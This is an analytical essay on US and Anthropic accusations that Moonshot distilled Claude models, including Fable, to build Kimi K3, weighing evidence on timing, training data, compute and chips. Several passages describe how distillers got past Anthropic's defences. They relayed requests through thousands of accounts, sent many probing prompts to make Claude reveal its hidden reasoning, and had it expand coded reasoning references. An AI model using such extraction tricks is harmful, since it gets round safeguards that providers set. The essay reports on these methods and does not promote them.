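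The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so neither was on sale then. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models and described the period loosely. Even so, the advisory is weak support for the accusation, because the accusation depends on which teacher models were available when, and the advisory is imprecise about that.

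The list for Moonshot is also odd. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models on it. The Claude models run from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 and then jump to Fable 5, with no Opus later than 4.1. Anthropic, which operates the models, says Moonshot mostly used Opus in the months before K3's launch. The agencies may have drawn on other sources, but they don't explain why the models between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 are missing.

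### What Anthropic says about Moonshot and Fable

*China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios's claim that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". Anthropic's September report does not confirm this, though it was an obvious place to do so.

Anthropic says the campaigns it found targeted its "Opus-class models". It says Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus. It saved at least some of the exchanges and, according to Anthropic, extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models. In the report's introduction, Anthropic says only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The report describes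 an attempt on Fable only in Zhipu's case.

Moonshot could still have sent some of its traffic to Fable, which was available for part of the period. The 300,000 relayed requests are only about 1.3% of the exchanges attributed to Moonshot, and Anthropic doesn't break down the rest by model. Anthropic also calls its cases examples, so its account may be incomplete.

Still, the omission counts somewhat against the Fable claim. Kratsios had already made the accusation, and Anthropic was publishing a detailed account of Moonshot's behaviour. If Anthropic's logs had shown heavy use of Fable, we would expect it to say so. But Anthropic had launched Fable with new defences against distillation and might not have wanted to reveal that they had failed. The government might also have asked it to withhold some information. The report is good evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, but the claim about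 Fable remains publicly unconfirmed.

Anthropic doesn't quite connect the distillation to K3 either. It says only that Moonshot used the material to train "its models", whereas for Alibaba it names the Qwen versions that it says benefited. Some of the exchanges also came too late for K3, because the count runs to the end of July. If the traffic was steady, about 4 million of the 23 million took place on or after launch day.

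The relayed requests also weaken one of the clues users found in July. A customer who asked Kimi its name through Moonshot's online service and got the answer "Claude" may have been talking to Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether Moonshot was still relaying requests after K3's launch. Testing the weights Moonshot published on 27 July avoids this problem, because a downloaded copy cannot relay requests unless its owner sets it up to do so.

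### The accuser keeps the logs

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly checked these figures. The company has an interest in the outcome because it competes with the developers it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In the February disclosure, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the logs. First, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, including one that involved 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Those reports make the practice more believable, though they can't confirm Anthropic's count for Moonshot. Second, a company inventing evidence would probably have made it fit the White House's accusation better, but Anthropic's report does not support the government's most prominent claim.

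The advisory may not be a fully independent check. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies' conclusions about Claude may rest partly on the same logs. The Chinese government's denial is also weak evidence, because it includes no records from Moonshot.

Mistaken attribution is a more realistic worry than fabricated evidence. Several developers may use the same intermediary, and Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool it linked to Alibaba were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who assigned the whole pool to one company would miscount that company's requests. The technical details attached to a request can reduce this risk, but Anthropic hasn't published enough of them for anyone else to repeat the attribution.

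Providers' logs also usually don't record what a customer does with an answer. The customer might train on it, use it to test another model, or throw it away. Anthropic says that most of Zhipu's more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June served to clean up material Zhipu had already extracted. Counting every exchange as a new example from the teacher would overstate what Zhipu gained.

The developer's own use of Claude sometimes fills this gap. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs contain something close to part of SenseTime's training record. Anthropic reports nothing as direct about K3.

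Anthropic could narrow the dispute over Fable without publishing anyone's conversations by releasing the number of exchanges between Moonshot's accounts and Fable on each day from 9 June to 16 July. METR, whose staff have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees since October, could check the counts and how Anthropic attributed the accounts. A total near zero would make it unlikely that Moonshot took much from Fable directly, though it could still have bought Fable's answers from a reseller. A large number for 9–12 June would show that Moonshot had the material in time for K3's main fine-tuning.

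The text itself may be harder to examine. Anthropic deletes Fable's traffic after 30 days in almost all cases. Unless it had set Moonshot's exchanges aside, it would have deleted those from June by about 12 July, four days before K3 came out.

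## How much time and data useful distillation takes

Even if Anthropic's logs showed that Moonshot had collected Fable's answers in June or July 2026, Moonshot would still have needed time to train on them. A large model can train on millions of a teacher's answers in a few hours, so two weeks is plenty for the training itself, although Xia's joke about the 15 days implies that it is absurdly short. Collecting good answers and finding out how to use them takes longer, and how much a strong model gains from them is disputed.

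### What changed after 2023

Early experiments suggested that training a model on a chatbot's answers taught it the chatbot's style but little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, which sounded a lot like ChatGPT. But according to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), when the researchers increased the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model from 25 million to 150 million tokens, its scores on tests of knowledge, coding and school mathematics barely changed. Gudibande and colleagues advised developers to work on better base models instead.

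Since then, base models have become much better, and teachers have begun to write out long chains of reasoning instead of just an answer. DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how much these changes matter by comparing two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen series. The model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's training data, with no reinforcement learning.

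The fine-tuning also took very little compute. R1's examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, so one pass over them takes 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is about 570 GPU-hours, or a little over an hour on the 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1. Several passes would take a few hours.

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere used far less data in their 2025 s1 experiment. They gathered about 59,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models, picked 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written, and used them to fine-tune another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers forced it to reason for longer. Training on all 59,000 examples took more than 50 times as many GPU-hours, and the resulting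 model got one more question right out of 30.

A thousand examples contain a few million tokens, far fewer than the 150 million that had helped so little in 2023, so more data can't explain the improvement. A thousand examples also can't teach a model much mathematics. More likely, they got the model to work through problems at length, with some checking, using what it had already learned in pretraining. The results from DeepSeek's smaller student models support this reading. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same 800,000 examples as the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 29% on the AIME, so most of the larger model's success depended on the abilities it had before this training.

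A strong base model can gain a lot from a small set of answers, and Moonshot had a very strong base model for K3. But the models that improved in these experiments had not yet learned to reason at length. Moonshot had its own reinforcement learning to teach K3 to do that, and a model that already reasons well has less to gain from examples of reasoning.

### What a closed model's answers contain

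In most of the experiments above, the researchers could read the teacher's full reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests current commercial models, which are closer to what a Chinese developer would copy. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning from three of them. The table gives the student's scores on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

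| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The jump on GSM8K overstates how much the student improved at math. Meta reports about 78% for its own post-trained version of the same model, so the student's 0.8% before training was mostly because it hadn't learned to set out an answer. On MATH, training on the teachers' reasoning raised the student's score by one to five points over training on answers alone. All three teachers produced similar students, which makes it hard to identify a teacher from how well its student performs.

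The experiment also varied how much of the reasoning the student saw. The student learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but summaries still helped, and final answers alone were generally the least useful. This matters because Anthropic now returns a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, partly to make copied answers less valuable.

Getting around such a defence takes time. One developer that Anthropic doesn't name sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different trick to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Moonshot instead used the coded reference to the hidden reasoning that Claude includes in its replies. It saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Moonshot lost no time if this method worked on Fable from the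 first day, but if Fable's new defences blocked it, finding a replacement would have used up part of the 15 days.

### Why closed models are harder to learn from

In ordinary fine-tuning, the student only ever sees text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone, it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made and has to continue from a situation it never met in training. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher's software then calculates how probable the teacher would have found each token, and training minimises the average of

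Σ [log q(yₜ) − log p(yₜ)]

over the student's own answers, where yₜ is the token the student wrote at step t, q is the student's probability for it and p is the teacher's. The student gets a correction at every token, including the ones just after its mistakes.

In Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, a student model scored 55% on the 2024 AIME after ordinary distillation and 74.4% with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation took about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning would have needed.

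On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which most frontier models don't expose, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Moonshot had them for its own models, so it could use this method to merge the nine specialised versions of K3, as Kimi's technical report explains. Fable could not have been a teacher in that step, because Moonshot didn't have its token probabilities.

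Researchers have found partial substitutes. Generative adversarial distillation, a Microsoft method from 2025, trains an extra model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewards the student for answers that the extra model misclassifies as the teacher's. A student with 14 billion parameters scored close to its teacher, GPT-5, on an automatic test of chat answers. This result calls for some caution because models that imitated style had already impressed people with their chat answers in 2023. *SODA* (2026) develops the idea further and still treats plain fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the usual method for closed models.

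All of these students are much smaller than K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's largest had 70 billion. DeepSeek's results suggest that a larger student learns more from the same examples, but K3 was also much closer in ability to its alleged teacher than any of these students were to theirs. The experiments show that distillation can be quick, but they are a poor guide to how many points a model like K3 would gain.

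### Twenty billion tokens in two weeks

The 15-day argument is easy to test with a training set of realistic size. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and that a developer could build a similar one from a closed model's answers.

If an average answer has 5,000 tokens, the set requires 4 million exchanges. At 3 million exchanges a day, roughly the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, collecting them would take about 32 hours. The answers would cost about $1 million at Fable's list price, a small amount for a company of Moonshot's size.

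Kimi reports that K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so one pass over the set takes 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This would take 4.2 hours on 2,048 chips, each running 400 trillion operations a second.

The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes. It also gives the collection time at 250,000 exchanges a day, roughly Moonshot's average from May to July by Anthropic's count.

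| Training set | Exchanges | Collection at 3 million a day | Collection at 250,000 a day | One pass for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens (about s1's size) | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 4.3 billion (R1's set) | 860,000 | 7 hours | 3.4 days | 55 minutes |
| 20 billion (Olmo 3's set) | 4 million | 32 hours | 16 days | 4.2 hours |
| 200 billion | 40 million | 13 days | 160 days | 42 hours |

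The last row is included because Lambert considers a dataset ten times the size of Olmo 3's "very reasonable". To collect that much from Fable before K3's launch, Moonshot would have had to work at Alibaba's peak rate almost continuously.

Training time is never the obstacle. Developers often make several passes over a fine-tuning set, and long examples use the chips less efficiently, but three passes over 20 billion tokens at half the speed would still take only about a day. Collecting the data could take too long. At Moonshot's average rate, collecting Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens would have taken a day longer than Xia's whole window, even if all of Moonshot's requests had gone to Fable.

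But that average may be too low an upper limit. Anthropic linked 5,380 accounts to Moonshot's relaying of customer requests, whereas Alibaba's peak traffic came from about 3,500. At Alibaba's peak rate per account, Moonshot's accounts could have carried more than 4 million exchanges a day. Lambert also thinks a typical exchange might use 10,000–25,000 tokens, which would cut the 16 days to between three and eight. A developer that wanted to improve only one skill would need far fewer than 20 billion tokens.

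### The work around the training run

The calculation omits most of what a development team would spend its time on. Raw answers include wrong solutions, refusals and leftovers from the trick used to extract the reasoning, so the team has to clean them. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges going through Zhipu's cleaning step in ten days in June. At that pace, 4 million exchanges would take more than seven weeks. But Zhipu was using Claude for the cleaning, through accounts that Anthropic kept closing. Moonshot could have cleaned Fable's answers with its own models, as fast as its chips allowed, and started while answers were still coming in.

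Then the team has to find out whether the answers help. Lambert says researchers have often seen a strong teacher unexpectedly make the student worse, because the new examples interact badly with the rest of the training data. He calls this "fundamentally a research problem". Developers usually deal with it by trying different mixtures of data and testing each result. These trials can be short or use a smaller model, but each one has to finish before the team can learn from it.

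Reinforcement learning takes the longest to repeat, and distillation does little to shorten it. Lambert points out that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which the model in training has to do itself. A teacher model can help by grading those answers or suggesting tasks.

Post-training took about nine days for Olmo 3 and about 13 days for the largest K2-Horizon model, which is consistent with this. Neither team was racing against a rival's release date, so a hurried developer might be faster.

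MiniMax may have been such a developer. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* gives the release dates around its quick switch to a new Claude model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and MiniMax released its own M2.5 on 12 February. If any of Opus 4.6's answers went into M2.5, the whole process took a week, but nobody has shown that any did. MiniMax might have been collecting the answers for a later model, and most of its 13 million exchanges must have been with older versions of Claude.

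Moonshot could plausibly spend four days collecting a dataset the size of R1's, two more finishing the cleaning, three on trials and one on the final run. That leaves five of the 15 days for testing and repairs. These durations are guesses, but they show that two weeks is enough for a late round of distillation on a nearly finished model, provided the developer already has accounts, software and a way to obtain the teacher's reasoning. Two weeks is too short for a developer that has to set all of these up from scratch or wants to rebuild its post-training around the new teacher.

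### How much of a model distillation explains

Even where there was time to distil, the teacher model may have contributed very little. In February, Lambert thought the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He estimated the combined traffic from Moonshot and MiniMax at 150–400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but still wouldn't call distillation crucial to either company. When Kimi K3 came out, he wrote in an Interconnects post about it that distillation from closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

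Lambert has built models and visited Moonshot, so his opinion is worth more than most, but he is judging a training process he has not seen. He also favours open models and worries that alarm about distillation will lead to bad laws. But people who take a harder line on China are similarly cautious. Toner, who told the Senate there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation, thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues for sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular company.

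Moonshot also had its own way to produce the kind of data it allegedly took from Claude. For K2, released a year before K3, it built simulated tools and users, had its models work through tasks with them, and used a model as a judge to keep the successful attempts. A developer with such a system has less need for a teacher model's records of agent work, though distillation could still save it effort in areas the system covers badly.

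Kratsios acknowledged in a White House memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) that distilled models don't fully replicate the originals, though they perform comparably on selected benchmarks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). He added that developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' reliability, Axios reported.

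K3 fits the memo's description. In Moonshot's own tests, reported on Kimi's model card, K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against Fable's 92.6%. It trails Fable on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (43.5% to 53.3%) and on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer (58.3% to 66.1%). But a slightly weaker model trained without any teacher would also match Fable on some tests and lose on others, so this pattern is not evidence of copying.

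A student may also overtake its teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to how well Anthropic distilled Sonnet from versions of Opus. If he is right, a developer could distil a rival's model and end up ahead of it, particularly if it added good reinforcement learning.

Anthropic disagrees with the view that distillation contributes only a little. It says its own research found significant gains in coding, agent work and logical reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected had collected. It also says the gains can spread to subjects the exchanges hardly mention, because the student picks up the teacher's general reasoning.

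There is some evidence against such spreading. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning on a card game and a navigation task. When the researchers changed the rules or the surroundings, reinforcement learning still raised scores by 3.5 to 11 points, while fine-tuning lowered them, in one case by 79.5 points. Another study found that a Qwen model distilled from R1 did worse on medical questions than the original Qwen model. But the first study used narrow tasks, and a developer that trains on millions of varied exchanges and then adds reinforcement learning might avoid the problem. Anthropic's claim about spreading is plausible for that developer but doubtful for one that copies a single skill.

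The claim about quantity is easier to believe, since s1 needed only 1,000 examples. It is also compatible with Lambert's opinion. He says that a developer without its own training methods for a skill can get "massive performance boosts" in that skill from a little distilled data. A large gain in one area may still be a small part of the model's overall quality, most of which comes from pretraining.

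Anthropic's statement is too vague to use as evidence about K3, though. The exchange counts it gives for campaigns in its report range from about 400,000 to 151 million, so "fewer" could mean almost anything. Anthropic hasn't said how large its student model was, how good it was beforehand or how many points it gained. The relevant test would use a student that started close to Fable's level.

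## How accurately outsiders can estimate a training run

Moonshot has not published how many tokens it used to pretrain Kimi K3, how many chips it had or how long the run took. Anyone who argues from K3's release date or cost has to estimate these figures. A defender can win a timing argument with rough estimates if the run would have taken too long even under the assumptions most favorable to the accuser.

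### Counting operations and counting chips

An outsider who knows a model's size and its amount of training data can estimate how many operations its training took. Moonshot disclosed both figures for K2, K3's predecessor, in *Kimi K2*. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), so at 40% utilisation it performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ a day. K2 would have needed about 87,000 chip-days, or 44 days on 2,000 H100s.

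The second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the number of days they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. It works even if the developer keeps the model's design secret. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT, for which OpenAI disclosed computing time equivalent to one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gives 2,500 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

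Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test both methods on it. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its 30.84 million H100-hours, at the roughly 40% utilisation Meta reported, give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16% more. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but had to assume a utilisation between 30% and 50% would have estimated 3.3–5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the correct figure.

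Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. A timing argument still needs hardware figures to convert operations into days.

### How errors carry through

Each input multiplies or divides the estimated training time, so an error in any input changes the estimate proportionally. For example, doubling the token count doubles the estimated number of days, while doubling the number of chips halves it.

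| Input | Do developers usually disclose it? | Size of a typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | yes for open-weight models, rarely for closed ones | 2-fold for K3 before its weights came out |
| Pretraining tokens | sometimes (K2 but not K3) | about 2-fold between the low and high guesses for K3 |
| Chip type and number format | partly | 2- to 4-fold |
| Number of chips | rarely | 10-fold or more |
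| Utilisation | rarely | about 1.3-fold either way from 40% |

Outsiders' launch-day estimate of K3's active parameters was less than half the figure Kimi later disclosed. Epoch AI came closer when it estimated that R1's first phase of reinforcement learning took about 8,000 rounds. The most comparable figure DeepSeek later disclosed is 10,400, for R1-Zero.

A chip works faster on shorter numbers, so an estimate depends on the number format used in training. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers named the chip but not the format, and Epoch AI says the choice of format could change the result fourfold. Data sheets for recent Nvidia chips list a second peak speed, twice as high, that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Someone who used that figure for an ordinary training run would halve the estimated time.

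Utilisation is a smaller problem, even though Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 of the models in one of its studies. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives figures for large models ranging from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

Independent errors partly cancel. If input i could be wrong by a factor fᵢ, the combined factor F is roughly

log F = √(Σ (log fᵢ)²)

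If three inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3.3. If all three were wrong by a factor of two in the direction that pushes the result the same way, the result would be wrong by a factor of eight.

Epoch AI grades its own estimates on a similar scale. It intends each grade as a 90% interval, which extends from the estimate by a factor of three in either direction for "Confident", ten for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". It grades its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, as "Speculative". The interval runs from about twice the compute of GPT-3 to nearly twice that of Grok 3, which xAI released two years after GPT-4.

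These grades suggest a test for a timing defence. If an outsider knows the cluster but could be wrong about the compute by a factor of three, the central estimate of training time has to be over 45 days to rule out a run of 15 days. It has to be over 111 days to rule out a run in the 37 days between Fable's first release and K3's launch.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This would be a bad way to look for copying. If distillation had raised a model's scores, the method would overestimate its training compute, and an investigator might accuse the developer of hiding chips. Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any analysis of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

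### How long large runs last

An outsider who doesn't know the hardware may rely instead on how long other developers took to train their models. The table gives some of the figures Epoch AI has collected.

| Model | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
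| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 days |
| MegaScale | February 2024 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 21 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Compute alone is a poor guide to training time. Falcon-180B took more than eight times as long to train as MegaScale, a run by ByteDance and Peking University, even though the two used almost the same compute.

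Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The longest runs would reach Epoch's nine-month limit around 2027 if they kept growing 1.4-fold a year, the rate it measured across 38 large language models. But training time barely changed between 2023 and early 2025 for the largest models in its list. All six models that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP trained for 89 to 104 days, although compute rose about 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3. Their developers got the extra compute mostly by using more or faster chips. The list has no models from 2026, so it doesn't show whether this has continued.

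K3's pretraining probably took 1–2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral Large and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which used compute in the same range, took 104 and 92 days to train. If Moonshot worked at that pace, it must have started K3 by mid-April 2026, well before Fable came out. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't establish a minimum training time, because MegaScale shows that a developer with enough chips can train much faster than usual.

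### Why an honest run can look too cheap

Training methods improve, so the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of three each year, with an interval of two to six. Hardware also improves, so a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing each year. The next table applies both trends to a training run that originally cost $100 million.

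| Years later | Cost if methods improve 2-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $37 million | $25 million | $12 million |
| 2 | $14 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $5 million | $1.5 million | $0.2 million |

At the central rate of cost decline, matching a model that cost $100 million to train should cost about $6 million two years later. Even at the slowest rate, the cost falls by 86%. A rival that matches the model for $6 million therefore did not necessarily copy it.

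DeepSeek-V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, matching GPT-4 should have taken about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then, and V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-4's compute is very uncertain and V3 is the better model. Still, V3's compute was not implausibly low for its date.

An honest follower looks even more suspicious when its compute is compared with that of the leaders' newest models. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After two years, a developer can match the old frontier model with a ninth of its compute, while the leaders' latest run uses 25 times as much compute as the old model. The follower then appears to use 1/225 of the leaders' compute. Its model should also be much weaker than the leaders' latest,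 so anyone comparing budgets has to compare abilities as well.

Distillation can't explain much of the threefold rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. Epoch AI drew that rate largely from models published between 2012 and 2023, most of which predate useful chatbots to copy. An accuser could object more strongly that later improvements are partly a result of copying, since widespread distillation of stronger models would look like better training methods. I don't know of a measurement that separates the effect of distillation from that of better methods.

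Moonshot's own figure for K3's efficiency gain is close to the trend. According to genaiassembling, K3's technical report says its training recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as that of K2, released a year earlier. Moonshot attributes the gain to changes in design and training that other developers can test. An outsider who assumed K3 used K2's recipe would overestimate the compute it needed by a factor of about 2.5.

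### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and the estimate of 50,000

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800. It put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Many people saw this as proof that DeepSeek had lied about V3's budget.

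Both numbers can be true. The smaller is the size of the cluster used for a single run. The larger is SemiAnalysis's estimate of all the chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, for trading, research, training and serving customers. SemiAnalysis thought that about 20,000 of these were H800s or H100s and that the rest were mainly H20s, a version for China with about 15% of the H100's peak speed. Some of the H20s were still on order. The full 50,000 chips would have had the combined speed of about 24,500 H100s.

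Later disclosures explain a small part of the difference. DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that it was serving V3 and R1 with about 1,800 H800s on average, and it mentioned in its longer R1 paper that it used older A100 chips for trial runs. Research also takes far more computing than the final runs. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12% of the research computing at the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025, not counting its video models. If the same share applied to V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours, DeepSeek's research would have used about 2,600 chips for a year.

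These uses add up to several thousand chips, far fewer than 50,000. V3's budget is therefore compatible with SemiAnalysis's estimate but doesn't support it. SemiAnalysis did not publish evidence that would let others check the total.

V3's cost depends on the chip-hours DeepSeek spent on it, regardless of what else the company owned, but the minimum time for a run depends on the largest cluster the developer could have assembled. If DeepSeek had used 20,000 H800s and H100s as efficiently as it used 2,048, it could have pretrained V3 in less than six days instead of 54.

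### Moonshot's chips

Michael Kratsios's accusation of 22 July covered hardware as well as distillation. He alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, chips from the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (post quoted by Stan). The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the US claim as covering both purchased systems and time rented on foreign clouds.

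Journalists have since found support for part of this. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, the most powerful Hopper chips. According to The Next Web, Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* treats these accounts as conflicting, but Moonshot could have used both Blackwell and Hopper chips.

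None of these reports gives the number of GB300s. The table shows how much difference GB300s could have made to K3's pretraining, assuming 40% utilisation. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, and a GB300 or B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast.

| Hardware | Days for 15.5 trillion tokens | Days for 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H200s | 14 | 27 |
| 20,000 H200s and 5,000 GB300s | 9 | 17 |
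| 20,000 GB300s | 6 | 11 |

If Bloomberg's number is right, the argument from chips is weaker than it seemed in July, because the hardware no longer rules out pretraining K3 after Fable's first release on 9 June. The Alibaba cluster alone could have pretrained K3 in about two weeks, using the low estimate of the amount of data. With ten more days for post-training, training would have taken 24 to 37 days in total, just short enough to fit between Fable's release and K3's launch. The better objection is still that Moonshot could hardly have collected enough of Fable's answers to make up much of the pretraining data.

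The 15-day version of the argument is stronger. To leave ten of the 15 days for post-training, Moonshot would have needed 14,400 to 35,200 GB300s on top of Alibaba's 20,000 chips. That is at least 200 racks of 72, and nobody has reported a purchase or rental by Moonshot on that scale.

K3's published weights are only weak evidence of its training hardware. Their 4-bit format runs directly on Blackwell chips but not on Hopper chips. However, OpenAI used the same format for its open-weight gpt-oss models, which it trained on Hopper H100s. NVIDIA lists GB300s as its test hardware for K3, but it used them to run the finished model.

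More specific evidence appeared in November, but it concerns a deal made too late for K3. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes financing records, seen by Bloomberg, for a deal that Moonshot signed in August to rent 32 servers. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. The 32 servers, with the usual eight chips each, would also have needed more than a year to pretrain K3.

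Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about four and a half times the US rate. If the low estimate of its data is right, K3's pretraining took about 6.7 million H100-hours, which would cost $13 million at $2 an hour and $60 million at a similar markup. Outsiders with a roughly correct estimate of a Chinese developer's computing can therefore still badly misjudge its spending.

### Export rules and provenance

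Whether Moonshot broke US export rules depends largely on whether it bought the chips, which would break the rules, or rented them, which was generally legal. The Next Web reports that a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed a channel for Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether Moonshot rented or bought them. On 6 November, Hess (2026) wrote in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that US law still did not stop cloud companies from selling computing to Chinese customers. The US then announced a rule to restrict remote access, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

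None of this is evidence about K3's training data. A developer can train on its own data with smuggled chips, or distil Claude with chips it rented legally. A breach could make Moonshot's denials less believable in general, but it would also give Moonshot a reason unrelated to distillation to keep quiet about its hardware.

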